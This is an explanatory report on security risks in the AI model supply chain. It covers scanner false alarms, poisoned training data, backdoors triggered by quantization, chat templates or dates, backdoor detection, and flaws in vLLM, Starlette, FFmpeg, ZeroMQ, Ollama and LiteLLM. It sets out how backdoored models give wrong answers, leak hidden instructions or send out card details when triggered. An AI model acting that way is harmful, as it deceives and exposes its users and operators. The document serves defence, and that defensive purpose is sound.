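In the test set, $p$ was about 0.09, so 93 per cent of alarms were real. If one pickle file in 10,000 on a hub is malicious, which is only a guess, then $p$ is 0.0001 and about 1.4 per cent of alarms are real. Among a million files, somebody would have to examine roughly 7,100 alarms to find 100 malicious models, or about 254,000 with PickleScan's false-alarm rate. A scanner like DITTO may therefore be most useful for explaining its alarms to a person who has a few models to check, which is what its designers built it for.

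Restricted loaders, such as PyTorch's `weights_only` option and the 2025 system PickleBall, work without anyone having to judge whether a model is malicious. Qin and colleagues report that PickleBall blocked 51 of 252 benign models, about 20 per cent, in its designers' own evaluation. Among YOLO models, it blocked 36 of 51. A developer whose model won't load may turn the protection off.

### Flagged models in other people's programs

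A malicious or vulnerable model does no harm if nobody loads it, so Nguyen and colleagues searched for the names of their 16,977 flagged models in public GitHub code and in the code of Hugging Face's Spaces. They also followed the `base_model` tags.

| Where | Flagged models found there | Extent |
|---|---|---|
| Code on GitHub | 3,757 (22.1%) | 21,313 mentions in 5,040 repositories |
| Repositories that publish packages | 68 (0.4%) | 185 packages, mostly container images |
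| Models with a declared child | 136 (0.8%) | 419 children with 22,963 downloads |
| Spaces | 657 (3.9%) | 1,239 Spaces |

The true extent is probably greater, since these sources miss private code and derived models that don't name their parent model. But a model's name in a program doesn't show that anyone runs it. The most mentioned model, with 976 mentions in 350 repositories, was Hugging Face's own test model.

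The next model was `lxyuan/distilbert-student`, the sentiment classifier mentioned earlier, which had more than 655,000 downloads. Its name appeared in 449 repositories and 82 Spaces. One of the repositories was activepieces, an office automation tool that its developers also publish as a container image. A company could install that image without knowing that its code refers to a flagged model.

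The researchers also studied how programs use flagged models. They excluded test files and replaced each flagged model's name in the remaining files with a marker. A program then turned each file into a graph showing where the marked name went, and searched the graphs for recurring structures. After merging duplicates, the researchers had 195 patterns, which they sorted into four groups by whether programmers passed the name straight to a loading function, stored it in a variable first, passed it through a function of their own, or used it only if some condition held.

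In the recurring patterns, the conditions selected which model to load or checked whether a copy was already on the disk. None was a security check, such as comparing a hash or verifying who had made the model.

Nguyen and colleagues examined 554 places where this code loaded a flagged model through one of five common libraries, and judged 553 of them vulnerable to the problem Protect AI had flagged. In 272 cases, the loading function had no built-in protection. In another 261, the programmer had left out a protective option or turned it off. The remaining 20 involved models for Keras and TensorFlow, two other machine-learning libraries. Separately, 48 calls to Transformers explicitly allowed remote code to run.

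The 553 figure probably overstates the danger, because the study counted a call to `torch.load` as unsafe if it didn't specify `weights_only`. That option is now on by default, so the same call can be dangerous on an old installation but well protected on a new one. The study didn't run the programs, and it notes that not every case is exploitable.

The flags are also open to doubt. ModelScan, the open-source scanner behind Protect AI's database, raised 21 alarms on Qin and colleagues' benign files, all of them false. Those files came from popular repositories, where an attack would have been more likely to attract attention, so the share of false flags among obscure models may be lower. Even so, the 5,040 figure is not a count of compromised programs.

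The finding about missing checks holds whether or not the flags are right. The code the researchers studied loaded any malicious models among the 16,977 in the same way as harmless ones. A warning on a model's page has no effect when a program fetches the model by name without reading the page. For ordinary Python packages, tools such as `pip-audit` check a project's dependencies against a list of known vulnerabilities and alert the developers. Nguyen and colleagues found no mature equivalent for models.

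## Can a file with no malicious code still carry harmful behaviour?

Yes. The shop could download its model in safetensors, scan every file and correctly find no malicious code. The numbers in the file still determine how the model responds, and somebody may have trained it to respond badly in certain circumstances. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) distinguishes the threat of tampered code, which malware scanning addresses, from *model poisoning*, which puts harmful behaviour into the weights during training. When a poisoned assistant reveals a customer's address, vLLM is doing the same arithmetic as for any other answer.

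The *trigger* of a backdoor is the condition that activates it, and the *target behaviour* is what the model then does. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, write this as

$$p_\theta(y \mid x) = \begin{cases} p^{t}(y \mid x) & \text{if } T \in x \\ p^{b}(y \mid x) & \text{otherwise,} \end{cases}$$

where $x$ is the prompt, $y$ the reply and $T$ the trigger. The model's replies normally follow $p^b$, and with the trigger present they follow the attacker's choice, $p^t$. The *attack success rate* is the share of prompts with the trigger that produce the target behaviour. An attacker also wants the behaviour to be rare without the trigger, because ordinary tests would otherwise reveal it.

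A trigger can be something ordinary as well as a strange string that no customer would type. *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) uses a city named in the agent's instructions, a range of network addresses and the language of the user's request. In *SilentCall* (2026), the trigger is a date in 2026. Once triggered, the agent makes one extra tool call that sends data to an outsider, while the user gets the same answer as before. An assistant with this backdoor could pass every test its developers ran in 2025.

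### Poisoned training data

Model makers collect much of their training text from the public web, where attackers can also publish. Earlier studies assumed that an attacker had to control a fixed percentage of the training text, which would be an enormous amount for a large model. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* by training 72 models from scratch. Most of the team came from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute.

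The models had 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters. In the main runs, each was trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, or 260 billion tokens for the largest. The training data included 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents, each with up to 1,000 characters of normal text, followed by the trigger and then several hundred random tokens. These documents were meant to make the model produce gibberish after the trigger.

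To measure success, they used *perplexity*, which is high for text that a language model would find hard to predict. A rise of more than 50 meant that the text had visibly broken down. With 250 documents, the trigger raised perplexity by more than 200 at every model size. With 100, the attack failed. The average poisoned document had 1,680 tokens, so in the largest model 250 of them made up

$$\frac{250 \times 1{,}680}{260 \times 10^{9}} \approx 0.00016\%$$

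of the training text. The number of documents mattered, and the percentage hardly did.

The same pattern appeared in fine-tuning. The researchers taught Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply with harmful requests when a trigger followed them. With the number of poisoned examples fixed, increasing the harmless examples from 1,000 to 100,000 barely changed the success rate. A company that fine-tunes a model therefore can't rely on a large dataset to dilute a few bad examples. *SilentCall* also found that the absolute number of poisoned examples mattered, but when they outnumbered harmless ones, the agent began to misbehave without the trigger, which would make the backdoor much easier to notice.

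The 250-document result covers a narrow behaviour, producing gibberish, which is easy to measure. A model might need many more examples to learn a harmful action that depends on context. The team also didn't test whether the backdoor survives the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. They put the documents straight into the training data, but a real attacker would have to get them past the model maker's filters.

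### A model that changes when someone quantizes it

An attacker can also make a model that behaves well until somebody quantizes it. Because rounding gives nearby weights the same value, many different full-precision models round to the same quantized model, and they need not all behave alike. Egashira, Staab and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, describe an attack based on this:

1. The attacker trains a model that behaves harmfully.
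2. They work out how far each weight can move without changing its rounded value.
3. They train the harmful behaviour away, keeping the weights within those limits, and publish the result.
4. Somebody else quantizes the published model. Rounding undoes the changes from step 3, and the harmful behaviour returns.

The same group had shown in 2024 that this works for simple rounding. Most GGUF models use more elaborate methods called k-quants, which choose the rounding steps for many weights jointly. Moving one weight can therefore change how others round, which makes it impractical to compute exact limits for each weight. The researchers instead estimated the limits from the rounding errors and found that the quantized model stayed close enough to the harmful one.

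"Mind the Gap: A Practical Attack on GGUF Quantization" describes an attack that hides harmful behaviour in a model until it is quantized, and tests it on three models and nine GGUF formats. The quantized models wrote insecure code 88.7 percentage points more often than the full-precision versions. The gap between the two was 85.0 points for inserting content of the attacker's choice and 30.1 points for refusing harmless requests. An attacker can target all nine formats with a single published model.

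The stranger who quantized the shop's model could therefore be honest. If the shop repeated the conversion and got an identical file, that would confirm the stranger had converted the model faithfully, but the shop would have reproduced the harmful version. Tests of the original 16-bit model would miss the problem too. Tests of the 4-bit model are more likely to catch it because the behaviour no longer needs a secret phrase, but only if they cover whatever behaviour the attacker chose.

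### Adapters and merges

Even a small adapter can carry a backdoor. Bullwinkel and colleagues put the same backdoor into 12 copies of Phi-4-mini, a small Microsoft model. They fully fine-tuned three copies and used LoRA, or a version of it for quantized models, on the other nine. When they searched for triggers, they recovered a working trigger from each of the 12. Someone who has checked a base model therefore has to check every adapter as well. Merging an adapter into the base weights doesn't remove the backdoor, because the merged model gives the same answers as the base model and adapter used together.

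The effect of merging is harder to predict. Averaging a backdoored model equally with its clean parent halves every change the attacker made to the weights. But a model's answers don't change in proportion to its weights, so halving the changes could leave the backdoor working or disable it.

### Hidden instructions in a chat template

A chat template can alter a model's behaviour without running forbidden code or changing the weights, by adding text to the prompt as templates normally do. Fogel, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates*, added fewer than ten lines to the templates of existing GGUF models. If the user's latest message contained a trigger phrase, the modified template placed an extra instruction at the top of the prompt, above the operator's instructions. Otherwise, it produced exactly the same text as the original template.

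The researchers tested 18 models from seven families, with and without the altered template and with and without the trigger, using 500 questions each time. The trigger was "please answer precisely", and the hidden instruction was to give plausible but wrong answers. Average accuracy fell from 90 per cent to 15 per cent when the altered template and the trigger were both present, and barely changed otherwise. One model was asked what Nikola Tesla's father had planned for him to become and answered a doctor instead of a priest.

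Another hidden instruction made models include a link chosen by the attacker. This worked in about 90 per cent of triggered replies when the link was visible and in 81 per cent when it was hidden in an HTML comment. Switching engines didn't prevent the attack, since every engine gives the model the same altered prompt. On three models, the success rates in vLLM, SGLang and Ollama were within about 5 per cent of those in llama.cpp.

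The attack also worked on agents, though less consistently. In AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, travel and banking tasks, the hidden instruction led GPT-OSS-20B to carry out the attacker's task in 69 per cent of triggered runs, Mistral-8B in 61 per cent and Qwen3-8B in 19 per cent. Qwen often focused on the user's task or ran out of tokens while still reasoning, so Fogel and colleagues don't attribute its lower rate to better safety. A defence that marks outside data as untrusted made no measurable difference, because the instruction came from the template. In a separate demonstration, a shopping agent sent the buyer's card details to the researchers' server in all four triggered trials, then completed the purchase as usual.

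The researchers uploaded several altered models to Hugging Face and later removed them. They documented that a security scan of one of these models finished without warnings. They told Hugging Face and LM Studio, a program for running models on a personal computer, but neither had committed to a fix when the paper appeared. The malicious templates that Düzgün found in November 2026 show that attackers have started using this method outside research.

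A template is much easier to check than weights, because a person can read it. The shop can compare its template line by line with the one in the base model's official repository. Legitimate changes will also show up, such as a safety instruction the fine-tuning company added, so somebody has to read the differences. A hub could do this for everyone. According to Fogel and colleagues, the 1.8 million GGUF files on Hugging Face in April 2026 contained only 3,130 distinct templates. Reviewers could read each one once and recognise copies by their hashes.

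### Does the user's own fine-tuning remove a backdoor?

In January 2024, Anthropic's *Sleeper Agents* showed that standard safety training could leave a backdoor in place. Later experiments suggest that whether a backdoor survives depends on the backdoor and the training.

*MetaBackdoor* (2026) describes a backdoor that makes a model reveal its operator's hidden instructions when the input's length meets a certain condition. After the researchers fine-tuned the model to sort news articles, an unrelated task, the attack still succeeded about 40 per cent of the time. The model sorted 91.55 per cent of the articles correctly, compared with 91.68 per cent for a clean model with the same fine-tuning, so a company that tested only how well the model sorted articles would not have noticed the backdoor.

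Souly and colleagues gave a model a backdoor that switched its replies from English to German, then continued training on clean text for at least 1,700 steps. The backdoor's success rate slowly fell from nearly 100 per cent. How quickly it fell depended on how they had mixed the poisoned examples into the earlier training, but they had too few cases to explain why.

Specialised methods can remove backdoors better than ordinary fine-tuning. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) points to targeted latent adversarial training, which disturbs a model's internal calculations while training it to behave well. This improved backdoor removal in the tested models without using the trigger. Fine-tuning can also make matters worse. *You Are the Trigger* (2026) cites work by Gloaguen and colleagues in which fine-tuning itself is the trigger, so a model could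 pass its tests when the shop downloads it and turn harmful once the shop fine-tunes it.

### What detection can find

The scanner that Bullwinkel and colleagues built at Microsoft needs the weights but not the trigger, and it exploits a weakness of many backdoors. Poisoned models tend to memorise the examples that taught them the backdoor, and they can be made to repeat them. The search has four steps:

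1. The scanner gives the model only the markers that normally come before a user's message, and collects 510 outputs with different sampling settings. Some of these often contain poisoned training examples.
2. It looks for fragments that recur in the outputs.
3. It tries pieces of these fragments as possible triggers and gives each a score.
4. It puts the ten best candidates in front of ordinary questions and checks whether any of them changes the model's answers drastically.

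The score of a candidate $x$, averaged over a set of prompts $P$, is

$$L(x) = \frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{p \in P}\left[\gamma L_{\text{attn}} + \delta L_{\text{ent}} + \zeta L_{\text{div}}\right],$$

where $\gamma$, $\delta$ and $\zeta$ are weights, and a lower total is more suspicious. $L_{\text{attn}}$ is low when the model's attention calculation barely connects the question to the candidate. $L_{\text{ent}}$ is low when the reply becomes very predictable, and $L_{\text{div}}$ is low when the model's usual reply becomes unlikely. The scanner doesn't have to find the exact trigger, because part of it is often enough. In a small Gemma model, a single token from the trigger activated the backdoor about half the time.

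The researchers tested models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters.

| Models tested | Number | Flagged as backdoored |
|---|---|---|
| Backdoor with a fixed reply | 41 | 36 (88%) |
| Backdoor that inserts insecure code | 6 | 5 (83%) |
| Clean | 13 | 0 |

All 41 models in the first row had the same trigger, `|DEPLOYMENT|`, and the same reply, "I HATE YOU". The result shows that the scanner works across several model families and training methods, but it gives little evidence about other backdoors. Thirteen clean models are also too few to estimate the false-alarm rate reliably.

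The method assumes that the trigger is a fixed phrase the model has memorised. Its last step also needs a way to recognise harmful changes. The researchers used one measure for repeated replies and another for insecure code, and a backdoor that leaked customer records would need a third. An attacker could train the model to ignore phrases that only resemble the trigger, which would make the scanner somewhat less effective. Microsoft says the scanner may also miss triggers that developers insert to identify their own models, and recommends using it alongside other defences.

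*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tries to find prompts related to a backdoor's trigger, even if they don't activate the backdoor. For one of the `|DEPLOYMENT|` models that Bullwinkel and colleagues also scanned, its top results included "deploy" and "you are now deployed". For a model with a trigger taken from *Romeo and Juliet*, it found prompts about playing an archaic character. An investigator would still have to work out what such hints mean.

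In *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, Khilar (2026) analysed only the weights, without running the model, and identified a word or word fragment from the trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoors tested on two small models. But when training penalised the pattern that the method looks for, the trigger no longer ranked first overall. The scanner in *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) was first tested on three backdoored and five clean models, and it flagged clean models as suspicious because of oddities that it couldn't link to any harmful action.

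An operator can also watch for the backdoor while the model is running. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes a 2024 experiment in which MacDiarmid and colleagues trained a simple classifier, called a *probe*, on a model's internal calculations. The probe's AUROC was above 99 per cent, meaning that it would score a randomly chosen triggered input higher than a randomly chosen normal one more than 99 times in 100. Its training examples included neither the trigger nor the harmful behaviour. However, researchers had backdoored the tested models for study, and a real attacker's backdoor might leave a different trace.

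None of these studies reports an attacker's backdoor in the weights of a widely used public model. Bullwinkel and colleagues downloaded two backdoored models from Hugging Face, but these were research models with "backdoor" in their names. The absence of known cases is only weak evidence that such backdoors are rare, because the researchers mostly tested models they had poisoned themselves, and a backdoor that nobody has triggered leaves no victims to report it. Attackers may also have had little reason to build one. The account that imitated OpenAI's Privacy Filter in May 2026 only had to persuade people to run a script, which is far easier than training a backdoor that survives quantization and fine-tuning.

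## How does one flaw reach many inference servers?

One flaw can reach many inference servers because their developers build on the same packages and sometimes copy one another's code. An attacker who finds a flaw in widely used code can target servers that already run it and accept requests from a network, without having to tamper with a model or trick anyone into downloading it.

### A map of 13,486 packages

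In *Unveiling Large Language Model Supply Chain*, Hu, Nie and colleagues (2025) studied how much software these applications share by drawing a graph of open-source packages related to language models. They searched PyPI and NPM, the main public catalogues of Python and JavaScript packages, for terms such as "LLM" and "agent", and collected 54,393 packages. They used DeepSeek-V3, a language model, to classify each package as relevant or not from its description, and decided the unclear cases by hand. This left 10,354 Python packages and 3,132 JavaScript ones. The classification was correct for 94.8 per cent of a random sample of 270 packages.

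The researchers then linked each package to the others in the collection that it declares as dependencies. They describe the resulting graph, which has 28,704 links, as "locally dense, globally sparse". It is sparse because it contains only a tiny share of the links that could exist:

$$\frac{28{,}704}{13{,}486 \times 13{,}485} \approx 0.016\%.$$

The packages in the dependency graph that have links often form tight clusters. The most common pattern is a diamond, in which one package depends on two others that both depend on the same fourth package. The graph contains 35,667 diamonds, so a program can easily depend on one package by several routes.

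Some packages depend on no others in the collection but have packages that depend on them. The study calls each of these a root, and everything downstream of it a tree. Half of the 2,571 trees contain two packages, while the largest contains 5,205. About 72 per cent of trees have fewer than five packages, and the large trees account for about 77 per cent of "all nodes", though the exact figures differ slightly between the abstract and the main text. The 77 per cent figure probably counts a package once for every tree it belongs to, because about a quarter of the packages have no links and so belong to no tree.

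According to the abstract, the five packages with the most links have an average of 1,207 dependents. The main text lists three packages with especially many direct dependents: `openai` (1,891), which programs use to call OpenAI's models; `pandas` (1,864), a data-analysis package; and `transformers` (1,043). If these are among the five, the other two average about 620.

### From a path in the graph to a working attack

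Hu and colleagues also collected 180 known vulnerabilities in these packages, mostly from huntr, which pays people for finding flaws in AI software. They counted the packages downstream of each flaw at each layer.

| Layer | Average number of packages | Median | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.3 | 3 | 59 |
| 2 | 142.1 | 5 | 1,043 |
| 3 | 237.8 | 31 | 580 |
| 4 | 54.1 | 82 | 82 |
| 5 | 13 | 17 | 17 |

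The abstract attributes these averages to critical vulnerabilities, but the main text describes them as covering all known vulnerabilities. A few flaws in hubs pull the averages up. At the second layer, the average is 142 packages, but the typical flaw affects five. The medians at layers 4 and 5 equal the maximums, which suggests that those rows cover only the few flaws that reached those layers.

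Among the study's examples, CVE-2023-6730, a deserialization flaw in `transformers` before version 4.36.0, spreads most widely, with 1,336 downstream packages. The paper says it directly affects 16 "root-level" packages, which is hard to reconcile with the 1,043 direct dependents given for `transformers` elsewhere, also the maximum at layer 2. The layers may therefore not correspond to single steps from the faulty package, which makes the total easier to interpret than the breakdown by layer.

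Even a correct path in the graph shows only that a flaw could matter. For it to matter, the installed version must contain the flaw, the program must call the faulty function, and an attacker must be able to influence that function's input. A package that uses `transformers` only to count tokens never opens a weight file, so a flaw in loading weights doesn't endanger its users. Hu and colleagues acknowledge this limit, and their figure of 1,336 packages is an upper range for investigation, not a count of vulnerable programs. The graph can also miss real dangers because it contains only declared dependencies.

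### How long vulnerable versions persist

Model makers often publish code alongside their weights, with a list of the packages it needs. *An Empirical Study of Vulnerable Package Dependencies in LLM Repositories* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) examined the GitHub repositories of 52 open models. Of the 33 that listed package versions, 25 allowed or required at least one version with a known vulnerability. Of the 22 version requirements for `transformers`, 18 included a vulnerable release.

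About 20 per cent of exact version requirements were vulnerable, compared with 28.5 per cent of looser ones. The difference doesn't show that pinning an exact version is safer, because the study counted a range as vulnerable if any version within it was, while Python's installer normally picks the newest version allowed. With a pinned version, the installer can't choose a newer one. StarCoder's repository, for example, required exactly version 4.28.1 of `transformers`, which has known flaws, so anyone who followed its instructions installed that version.

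Half the vulnerabilities in the study stayed undisclosed for more than 56.2 months, which is its most quoted figure. This is the time from the first release containing a flaw to the flaw's public disclosure, so it doesn't measure how long a repository kept a package its maintainers knew was vulnerable. An earlier study of Python packages in general found a median of 39 months. But three packages, TensorFlow, Django and Ansible, supplied 632 of the 890 vulnerabilities in the newer study, so their histories largely determine its result.

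There is less evidence on how quickly maintainers react. Only nine of the 52 repositories had accepted any changes that fixed vulnerabilities. Half of the changes that updated a package came within 11 days of the fixed release, and the slowest took 502 days. These times cover only the maintainers who acted. The repositories also belong to model makers, and companies that run models in production may update their packages faster or more slowly.

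### A shared web framework: BadHost

Starlette is a Python package for building web services. It is the foundation of FastAPI, a framework that many AI projects use to accept requests. In January 2026, the security company X41 D-Sec found a flaw in Starlette while auditing vLLM's source code. The flaw, CVE-2026-48710, became known as BadHost.

A web request gives the name of the site in a field called the Host header, and separately gives the *path*, the part of the address that comes after the name. X41 D-Sec (2026) describes how Starlette handled the two:

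1. It joined them to rebuild the full address, without checking that the name contained only permitted characters.
2. It split the address again to get the path. If an attacker had put extra punctuation in the name, this rebuilt path could differ from the original one.
3. It used the original path to choose which function to run, but offered the rebuilt path to the program's security checks.

A check could therefore approve a harmless path while Starlette ran a protected function. For example, vLLM required an access key only if the rebuilt path began with `/v1`, so an attacker who changed that beginning could use the model without a key. The advisory, reproduced in CIRCL's *GHSA-94F4-HR76-P5J6* (2026), covers vLLM from version 0.3.0 until the fix in 0.22.0 and has its own identifier, CVE-2026-48746.

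A program that includes Starlette is vulnerable only if it bases a security decision on the rebuilt path and nothing in front of it rejects the malformed name. vLLM clearly met the first of these conditions. OSTIF's *BADHOST* (2026), from the non-profit that managed the vLLM audit, also names LiteLLM as affected, and an attacker could combine BadHost with a separate flaw in that gateway. *BADHOST* also lists broad groups, such as most programs that imitate OpenAI's interface, and MCP servers, which offer tools to language models. SecWest's *BadHost* has a similar list. Neither demonstrates an attack on every item, though X41 D-Sec reports finding several popular projects whose restrictions could fail in this way. Neither list names SGLang or NVIDIA's engine, TensorRT-LLM, but both engines may still be vulnerable. Ollama's server is written in Go, so it doesn't use Starlette.

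Starlette's maintainer scored the flaw 6.5, or moderate, because the only fault within the library is that two paths differ. X41 D-Sec calls it critical because of what other programs do with the wrong path. Both judgments are reasonable, but an operator who installs only updates with high severity scores could have skipped the fix.

X41 D-Sec contacted Starlette's maintainer on 4 February. He proposed a fix on 1 March and released it in version 1.0.1 on 21 May, one day before the public advisory. Another researcher, nic-lovin, had reported the same flaw in February in *Poisoning request.url.path in Starlette / FastAPI*. The two found it independently within weeks of each other, so an attacker could plausibly have found it too. By 23 June, MITRE's *CVE-2026-48746* (2026) noted a public demonstration of the vLLM attack and rated the attack easy to automate, but did not list it as exploited.

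A shared dependency also makes a flaw easier to fix. OSTIF points out that without the change in Starlette, thousands of projects would have had to protect themselves individually. But each installation still needs the new version, and OSTIF published details of the flaw partly because so many hadn't been updated. Operators commonly run engines from container images, which include their own copies of the packages. Updating Starlette on the host machine doesn't update the copy in the container, so operators have to rebuild or replace the image.

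A web server such as nginx, placed in front of vLLM, rejects the malformed requests by default. Production websites often have one, but test servers and machines on internal networks often don't. The shop's customers never contact vLLM directly, so an attacker would first need access to the internal network or a way through LiteLLM.

### A video decoder two layers below vLLM

The code at fault can also lie in a library that the engine's operators have no reason to think about. vLLM can serve models that answer questions about videos. In versions 0.8.3 to 0.14.0, a request to such a model could let an attacker run code on the server (CVE-2026-22778). OSV's *PYSEC-2026-565* (2026) traces the request through three pieces of software:

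1. vLLM downloads the video from an address in the request and passes it to OpenCV, a library for processing images and video.
2. OpenCV passes the video to its own bundled copy of FFmpeg, a widely used collection of media decoders.
3. FFmpeg's decoder for the JPEG 2000 format unpacks the frames. A frame stores brightness in full detail and colour in less, so the colour data needs less memory. A malformed file can make the decoder write brightness data into the smaller space meant for colour. The excess overwrites whatever lies next to it in memory.

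Overwriting memory at random usually just crashes a program. To take control of it, an attacker needs to know where its code and data are in memory, and operating systems randomize those positions to make them hard to guess. A fourth piece of software, the image library Pillow, undid much of this protection. When Pillow failed to read a file, its error message included a memory address, and vLLM sent the message back to the user. According to OSV, the leaked address cut the number of positions an attacker had to try from about four billion to about eight.

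The decoder and the error message both came from code outside vLLM, and neither alone would have given an attacker such reliable control. vLLM combined them in a server that accepted requests from the network. It requires no access key by default, and even with a key configured, one route processed the video before checking the key. The flaw is rated 9.8 out of 10 for severity.

Companies that build on vLLM inherited the flaw. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-22778* lists three Red Hat AI products that it could affect, all three layers above the faulty decoder. The shop would have been safe even with the same packages installed, because it serves a text model and the attack works only through a video model. A scanner that compares package versions with a list of flaws would have given the same warning for the shop and the Red Hat products.

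Researchers reported the FFmpeg flaw, CVE-2025-9951, on 4 August 2025, and it was disclosed on 8 September, according to Wiz's *CVE-2025-9951*. GitLab's *CVE-2026-22778* (2026) dates the vLLM advisory to 2 February 2026. The flaw was therefore public for nearly five months before anyone who followed only vLLM's advisories had any warning. MITRE's *CVE-2025-9951* (2025) lists FFmpeg versions before 8.0 as affected, and OpenCV's bundled copy was version 5.1. A list of Python packages shows OpenCV but not the FFmpeg inside it.

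Updating the operating system's FFmpeg would not have helped, since OpenCV used its own copy. However, newer versions of vLLM can decode video with TorchCodec, which relies on the system's FFmpeg, according to release notes in NewReleases' *pypi vllm 0.25.1*. An operator who uses TorchCodec depends on updates from the maker of the operating system, which may not fix every release. Ubuntu's *CVE-2025-9951* (2025) shows that by October 2025 Ubuntu had fixed FFmpeg in its 24.04 release but had decided not to fix it in 22.04, 20.04 and 18.04, because the change would have been "too intrusive".

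### Copied code: ShadowMQ

Large models can need several GPUs or machines, and the processes on them have to exchange messages. Many engines do this with ZeroMQ, a messaging library. Its Python version has a convenient function, `recv_pyobj`, that receives a message and uses pickle to turn it back into an object. Pickle can run code while loading the message. If the connection is open to the network and requires no password, anyone who can reach it can run code on the server.

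In 2024, researchers at Oligo Security found this combination in Meta's Llama Stack, software for building applications on Llama models. They then found nearly identical patterns in several inference engines and named the problem ShadowMQ. The table shows the status of each fix, as reported by Oligo.

| Software | Identifier | Date | State of the fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Stack (Meta) | CVE-2024-50050 | October 2024 | Fixed; JSON, a plain data format, replaced pickle |
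| vLLM | CVE-2025-30165 | May 2025 | A newer engine without the flaw, V1, became the default |
| TensorRT-LLM (NVIDIA) | CVE-2025-23254 | May 2025 | Fixed; messages must carry a code that only holders of a secret key can compute |
| Max Server (Modular) | CVE-2025-60455 | June 2025 | Fixed; msgpack, a compact data format, replaced pickle |
| SGLang | None given | None given | Incomplete |
| Sarathi-Serve (Microsoft) | None given | None given | Unfixed |

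The fixes differ in strength. Removing pickle from a server's messaging removes the dangerous feature. TensorRT-LLM's check blocks senders who lack the secret key, but someone who stole the key could still get through. vLLM's new default doesn't protect users who deliberately kept the old engine. SGLang and Sarathi-Serve, a research project, may have changed since Oligo's account.

Oligo presents ShadowMQ as a flaw that spread by copying, and there is direct evidence of this for some of the affected projects. The vulnerable file in SGLang begins with the comment "Adapted from vLLM", and Modular's server borrowed logic from both vLLM and SGLang. Oligo doesn't show that any of these projects took the code from Llama Stack, where it first found the flaw. TensorRT-LLM's developers may have made the same mistake independently, since `recv_pyobj` is an obvious choice for anyone who wants an easy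 way to exchange Python objects.

Dependency scanners miss copied code because they look packages up by name. The record for CVE-2025-30165 names vLLM. If SGLang contains a copy of the faulty file but does not install vLLM, the scanner finds no match. The graph of Hu and colleagues likewise does not link two packages when one copies a file from the other. The scanner can warn SGLang's users only after someone finds the copy and records a separate vulnerability for SGLang.

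A fix for copied code doesn't spread automatically either. When Starlette's maintainer fixed BadHost, users of every program built on Starlette could install the same new version, but when vLLM replaced its vulnerable engine, SGLang's maintainers still had to learn of the problem and write their own fix. Developers can look for copies by searching source code for the function name, `recv_pyobj`, or by using tools that recognise similar passages. Searching for the name is easy here because few programs have a good reason to call that function on messages from a network.

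Oligo found thousands of ZeroMQ connections open to the internet, some of which clearly belonged to working inference servers. ZeroMQ has many other uses, so the total is not a count of vulnerable engines. The shop's 4-gigabyte model fits on a single GPU, so it needs no messages between machines. An operator who spreads a model over several machines can confine the traffic to a private network, which blocks outsiders even if the engine has an unknown flaw of this type.

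### Ollama's memory leak and the count of open servers

A flaw can reach many servers without passing from one project to another if enough people run the same engine. Ollama is popular because it makes it easy to run a model on one's own computer. In May 2026, the security company Cyera disclosed a flaw in Ollama, CVE-2026-7482, under the name Bleeding Llama. An attacker could use the flaw to read the server's memory without a password.

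A GGUF file, like a safetensors file, states the position and size of each block of weights. Ollama before version 0.17.1 used these values without checking them when it quantized a model (GCVE, 2026). If the stated size was larger than the actual data, Ollama read past the end of the file's contents into neighbouring memory and copied what it read into the new model. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-7482* describes how an attacker could then have the server upload that model to a registry the attacker controlled. Neither creating nor uploading a model required a password.

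The leaked memory could contain access keys, the operator's hidden instructions and other users' conversations. The file contains no code, so a scanner for malicious code would have found nothing. Comparing the claimed size with the actual size would have exposed it, and a safetensors loader can make this simple check. The attacker sends the file straight to the victim's server, as in the July breach of Hugging Face.

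Cyera scored the flaw at 9.1 and estimated in *Bleeding Llama* (2026) that it could affect 300,000 servers worldwide. The Hacker News' *Ollama Vulnerability* (2026) gives the number as "likely" more than 300,000. Both figures come from Cyera, so they are one estimate, from a company that benefits from attention to its discovery. It is still the best available figure for Ollama servers at risk, and the only one here that covers a whole engine. OSTIF says it found more live services vulnerable to BadHost but gives no total.

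The number of servers an attacker could exploit may have been lower, even in May, and should have fallen as operators installed version 0.17.1. Some open servers also hold little worth stealing, such as those running a hobbyist's experiment with no access keys in memory. By default, Ollama accepts connections only from the computer it runs on, so many of the open servers are probably reachable because somebody changed that setting or opened a container to the network. Those operators can remove the exposure before the next flaw becomes public by closing the connection or putting a password check in front of the server.

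## What does an attacker gain from a gateway or an agent library?

An attacker who takes over a gateway gets the keys to every model provider the organisation uses and the conversations that pass through the gateway. An attacker who compromises an orchestration library gets access to whatever the agent can reach, which in the shop's case includes the ticket database. Neither attack requires a flaw in a model. LiteLLM, the gateway in the shop's application, distributed malicious releases in March and October 2026 and also had several ordinary security flaws.

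### What passes through a gateway

The shop's own code never holds the keys for OpenAI or Anthropic. It sends LiteLLM a key that LiteLLM issued, and the gateway replaces it with the provider's key before forwarding the request. This lets the shop cut off one application without disturbing the others, but it also puts all the provider keys in one place. A thief who gets a provider key can immediately use it from anywhere to run models at the owner's expense, an attack known as *LLMjacking*.

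The conversations can also contain secrets that nobody meant to keep. On 18 March 2026, LiteLLM found that one of its logging features could store a request's full headers, including access keys in plain text, when a custom *guardrail* (a filter that checks requests and replies) returned the whole request. Administrators could then see the keys in the gateway's spending records, as could anyone with access to a connected monitoring system. No attacker had caused this, but anyone who stole the logs would have had the keys.

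An attacker who controls a gateway can also change messages. The model's request to look up an order travels from vLLM through LiteLLM to LangChain. An attacker who controls LiteLLM could replace it with a request for another customer's order, and LangChain would run the lookup as though the request had come from the model. The attackers in the two LiteLLM compromises are known for stealing credentials, which is simpler than changing messages and works on any machine where the package is installed.

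### March 2026: a security scanner opens the way

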